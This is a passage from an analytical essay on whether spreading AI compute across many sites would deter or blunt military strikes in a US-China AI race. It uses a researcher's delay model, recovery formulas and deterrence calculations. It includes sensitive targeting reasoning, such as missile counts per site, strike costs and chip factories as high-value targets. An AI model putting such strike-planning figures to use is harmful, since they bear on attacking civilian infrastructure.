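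The value of extra sites depends partly on whether a rival could find the project it fears in time to strike it. Satellites can find large data centres, but images of the buildings and cooling equipment do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Wildeford and Delaney mention a strategy in which the United States makes it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced its AI work is and where to strike. If that worked, sites doing ordinary work would act a little like the empty MX shelters, because an attacker that feared one particular project would have to hit every site where it might be. These extra aim points would add no cost, since the owner wanted the ordinary work done anyway. But a spy inside the company could reveal the project's location in a day, and no published evidence shows how well a company could keep it secret.

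### How long a strike would delay a project

One researcher posted a quantitative model on an online forum to estimate how much delay a strike would cause. The model relies heavily on other people's forecasts, so its figures are rough, but its assumptions are explicit.

The researcher began with a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train a model at a given level, such as superintelligence. Effective compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the methods that run on them. If a new method trains the same model with half the calculations, every chip counts double. The model then has three further steps:

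1. It projects the compute that the United States and China will have, using a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing sites. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips.
2. It estimates how fast methods improve. Researchers need compute to run experiments, so a country that loses chips also makes slower progress on methods.
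3. It removes some of the compute, runs the projection again, and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

The researcher varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, and whether it kept attacking.

| Attack | Effect on the defender's schedule |
|---|---|
| One strike on 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but falling as more chips are installed |
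| Both together | Peak delay not much longer, but the effect lasts for longer |
| Both, then 90% of all new compute every month | Much more effective than the others |

In the researcher's analysis, no attack launched in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by more than three years. Overall, the researcher estimated that strikes on compute would delay superintelligence by one to five years, and even that would require hitting several dozen data centres and chip factories.

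The single strike has a small effect, even though it can destroy 90% of a country's AI compute, because the country's compute is growing. If a country installs more chips each year than the year before, most of the chips it will ever use do not exist yet, so a strike cannot destroy them.

### If the defender stops building

This result holds only if the defender keeps building at the planned pace after the attack. The researcher acknowledged that private investors and insurers might be reluctant to pay for buildings that a rival had shown it would bomb, and that a government might have to pay instead.

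A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's compute doubles every D months, and a strike destroys a share s of it. If the country still installs every chip it had planned to, the time it needs to get back to where it was is:

recovery time = D × log₂(1 + s)

If new building slows in proportion to what the country lost, so that losing half its chips also halves what it adds each month, the time is:

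recovery time = D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

The table uses a doubling time of ten months, the pace at which the power of the largest single site has grown. Total compute may grow faster or slower, which would change all the figures by the same proportion.

| Compute destroyed | Recovery time, building as planned | Recovery time, building slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 10 months |
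| 75% | 8 months | 20 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 33 months |
| 99% | 10 months | 66 months |

In the middle column, a single strike never delays the project by more than one doubling time, however thorough it is. The delay is even shorter for more distant goals. If the project needs four times the compute the country had on the day of the strike, losing 90% delays it by only about three months. In the last column, the delay is 33 months whatever the goal, so the owner's ability to keep building matters more than the number of chips that survive.

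Construction in the Gulf states mostly continued after the Iranian attacks, which gives some support to the middle column. But those attacks hit three Amazon sites, and nobody was trying to stop the Gulf from building AI. A company that had lost nine-tenths of its chips would also have lost most of the income that pays for new ones. A likely outcome lies between the two columns, closer to the middle column if the government pays.

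An attacker could also force the slower recovery by continuing to strike. Destroying 90% of existing compute and then 90% of all new compute leaves the country with a tenth of what it would have had at every date, which at a ten-month doubling time is again a delay of 33 months. The researcher combined the attack on new compute with the destruction of chip factories, which also cut the supply of new chips by about 90%, so only about one planned chip in a hundred would go into service.

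Splitting compute gives the most protection against a campaign of this kind, because the attacker has to find and hit each new site as it opens. In September 2025, 831 data centres were under construction, many of them not for AI. An attacker would need about 12,500 cruise missiles to hit each one ten times, which is 16 times the number of Tomahawks the US Navy requested in its 2027 budget. Small sites might take fewer missiles each, but they are harder to find.

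### Pooling what survives

The defender can also reduce the effect of a strike by reallocating its remaining chips. In one version of the delay model, the government takes control of 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built afterwards, and gives it to the leading AI developer, which uses all of it for research and training. This almost cancels the effect of striking both data centres and chip factories.

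The leading developer normally has only part of its country's compute, and uses some of that to serve customers. If it has a quarter of the total and serves customers with 37% of its share, as in the delay model, about 16% of the country's compute goes to its research. If a strike then destroys half of all compute and the government gives the leader 90% of the rest, the leader has 45% of the original total, almost three times what it used for research before. With the same 90% handover, the attacker would have to destroy more than four-fifths of the country's compute to leave the leader with less for research than it had before the strike.

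An attack on chip factories alone could therefore backfire. In the researcher's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into pooling American compute, which leaves the leading American developer better off than if China had done nothing. Pooling also turns other companies' data centres into extra aim points that the leading developer did not pay for.

The calculation is too favorable to the defender. Chips in different places do not add up to one large cluster. With methods such as DiLoCo, running a job over eight sites was like losing a third of the chips. Companies that gave up their compute would also leave their own customers without service, and pooling could take months of legal and engineering work. But a government that expected an attack could prepare for pooling in advance, which would cost far less than building more sites.

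### How much has to survive

Soule and Davison could say how much of the MX force had to survive. They assumed 1,000 warheads, ten on each of 100 missiles, so they accepted the loss of about 210 of the 310 missiles in their 1979 base case. The surviving missiles had to be numerous enough to make an attack a mistake, but they did not have to keep up with the Soviet force.

An AI project's chips do not retaliate against an attacker, and losing a third of them slows the work by roughly a third. Each extra site that survives is useful, but no particular number of surviving sites makes an attack pointless.

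An attacker that wants to catch up, rather than stop the project for good, does face a threshold. About 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. To reduce American compute to its own level, China would have to destroy about 86% of it, or 81% if China's share is 14%, as in the delay model. Destroying half would still leave the United States with more than twice as much as China.

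American AI compute may already be spread across enough sites to make a disabling strike difficult. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. Even if all of them were American, which they are not, they would hold only about 64% of American compute, so an attacker that disabled every one would leave about 36% intact. But the list's share of world compute could be as high as 79%, in which case it could cover nearly all American compute. The unlisted sites are also mostly smaller and less suitable for training the largest models. Still, they were built for ordinary business reasons, so they increase the size of the attack China would need without anyone spending money on deterrence.

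The same comparison is much worse for China, which starts with a small share of compute. If the United States destroyed half of Chinese compute, its lead would grow from about seven to one to fourteen to one. Splitting compute across sites is therefore more valuable to the country that is behind, but that country also has fewer chips to spare for the inefficiency.

### Chip factories

Adding data centres does not protect the factories that make their chips. The researcher behind the delay model counted fewer than about ten factories that make and package the most advanced chips, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and estimated that losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. At the earlier price of about $260 million for fifty cruise missile hits per site, striking ten factories would cost about $2.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of striking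 the 99 listed data centres equally hard. Splitting chips among more data centres would not change this, because the chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

The value of this target depends on timing. At a ten-month doubling time, a country installs half of its final compute in the last ten months before a project finishes. A strike on the factories 20 months before the end would therefore affect three-quarters of the chips the project needs. Ten months before the end it would affect half, and three months before only about a fifth. (Chips take time to ship and install, so the real shares would be lower.)

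A government would probably want evidence that a rival was close to superintelligence before striking, and that evidence would arrive late, when most of the chips were already in place. The researcher thought strikes would be most useful early, when nobody could justify them. The number of sites would matter only after the factories stopped mattering and the attacker had to hit the data centres directly.

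An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also cut China's own supply, because Chinese companies depend on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes. The United States depends on the same factories. A country that expected to lose the AI race might still accept the loss of supply, since a freeze hurts the faster builder more.

### Does the price of a strike matter?

Striking fifty targets at the earlier estimate of $57 million each would cost about $2.9 billion, a small sum for a large military. A country planning such an attack would worry much more about the response. If the victim had even a 1.2% chance of replying by destroying a 10-gigawatt cluster worth $240 billion, the expected loss would equal the price of the missiles. A nuclear reply would cause losses too large for this kind of comparison.

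Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness of the proposal. They point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war even if it used only a cyberattack, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination instead.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, caused an argument about the same risk in August 2026. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends, among other things, a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how Washington could step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, treated sabotage and cyberattacks as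 less likely to bring large-scale retaliation, and missiles and bombs as the last resort and the most dangerous option. TechRadar's headline greatly oversimplifies his position. In response, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

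Ukraine hit five data centres in Russia in October 2026, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years, and Russia had already struck Ukrainian data centres, so its response is weak evidence about what the United States or China would do after a surprise attack in peacetime.

A government weighing a strike would have to compare roughly these amounts:

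fall in the chance of domination × loss from domination, against chance of a major war × loss from war + cost of the weapons

Suppose, for illustration, that striking five sites would only delay the rival, lowering the chance of being dominated by 10 percentage points, and would carry a 20% chance of a major war. The government should strike only if it thinks domination is more than twice as bad as the war. If the rival split its compute over fifty sites, the attack would have to be much larger, raising the chance of war to 40%, and more compute would survive, cutting the benefit to 5 points. Domination would then have to be more than eight times as bad as the war to justify a strike. The price of the weapons barely affects the decision in either case.

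The best argument that extra sites would deter a strike is that attacking them all would be more provocative. The researcher behind the delay model thought China might be able to present a strike on a handful of data centres as a limited act and offer to negotiate, which would make it harder for the United States to justify retaliating in full. An attack on dozens of places in the American interior could not look limited. Supporters of the MX shelters also hoped to deter an attack, but by making it use up too much of the Soviet force to be worthwhile. The argument from provocation does not depend on the attacker running short of missiles.

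The opposing view is that a desperate state would strike despite the added sites. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from a scenario in which China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence first. A government in that position might accept almost any risk of war, in which case having fifty sites would make the war larger without preventing it.

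The premise is doubtful, though. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the technology or keep its nuclear weapons safe from it. Even a desperate state could only delay its rival, by at most about three years in the final stage if the researcher's figures are right, and the rival would then have strong reasons to hurry and to move its AI work into hardened military sites.

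A Chinese strike on American compute would be harder than an American strike on Chinese compute, because China would have to hit many more targets across an ocean with forces less able to reach them. The researcher considered such a strike almost infeasible, and expected that if the United States struck Chinese compute in return, China would end up further behind than before.

A nuclear power with no large data centres of its own would have no compute to lose in such a reply. The researcher suggested that its leader might threaten strikes on both the American and Chinese projects to gain time for negotiation. A smaller power would also have fewer long-range missiles, so the number of sites would matter more. With 100 cruise missiles, and 15 needed for each site, it could strike six sites. It could hit them all if a company kept its chips at five sites, but if the company had spread the same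 chips evenly over 23, about three-quarters of the chips would be at sites it could not strike.
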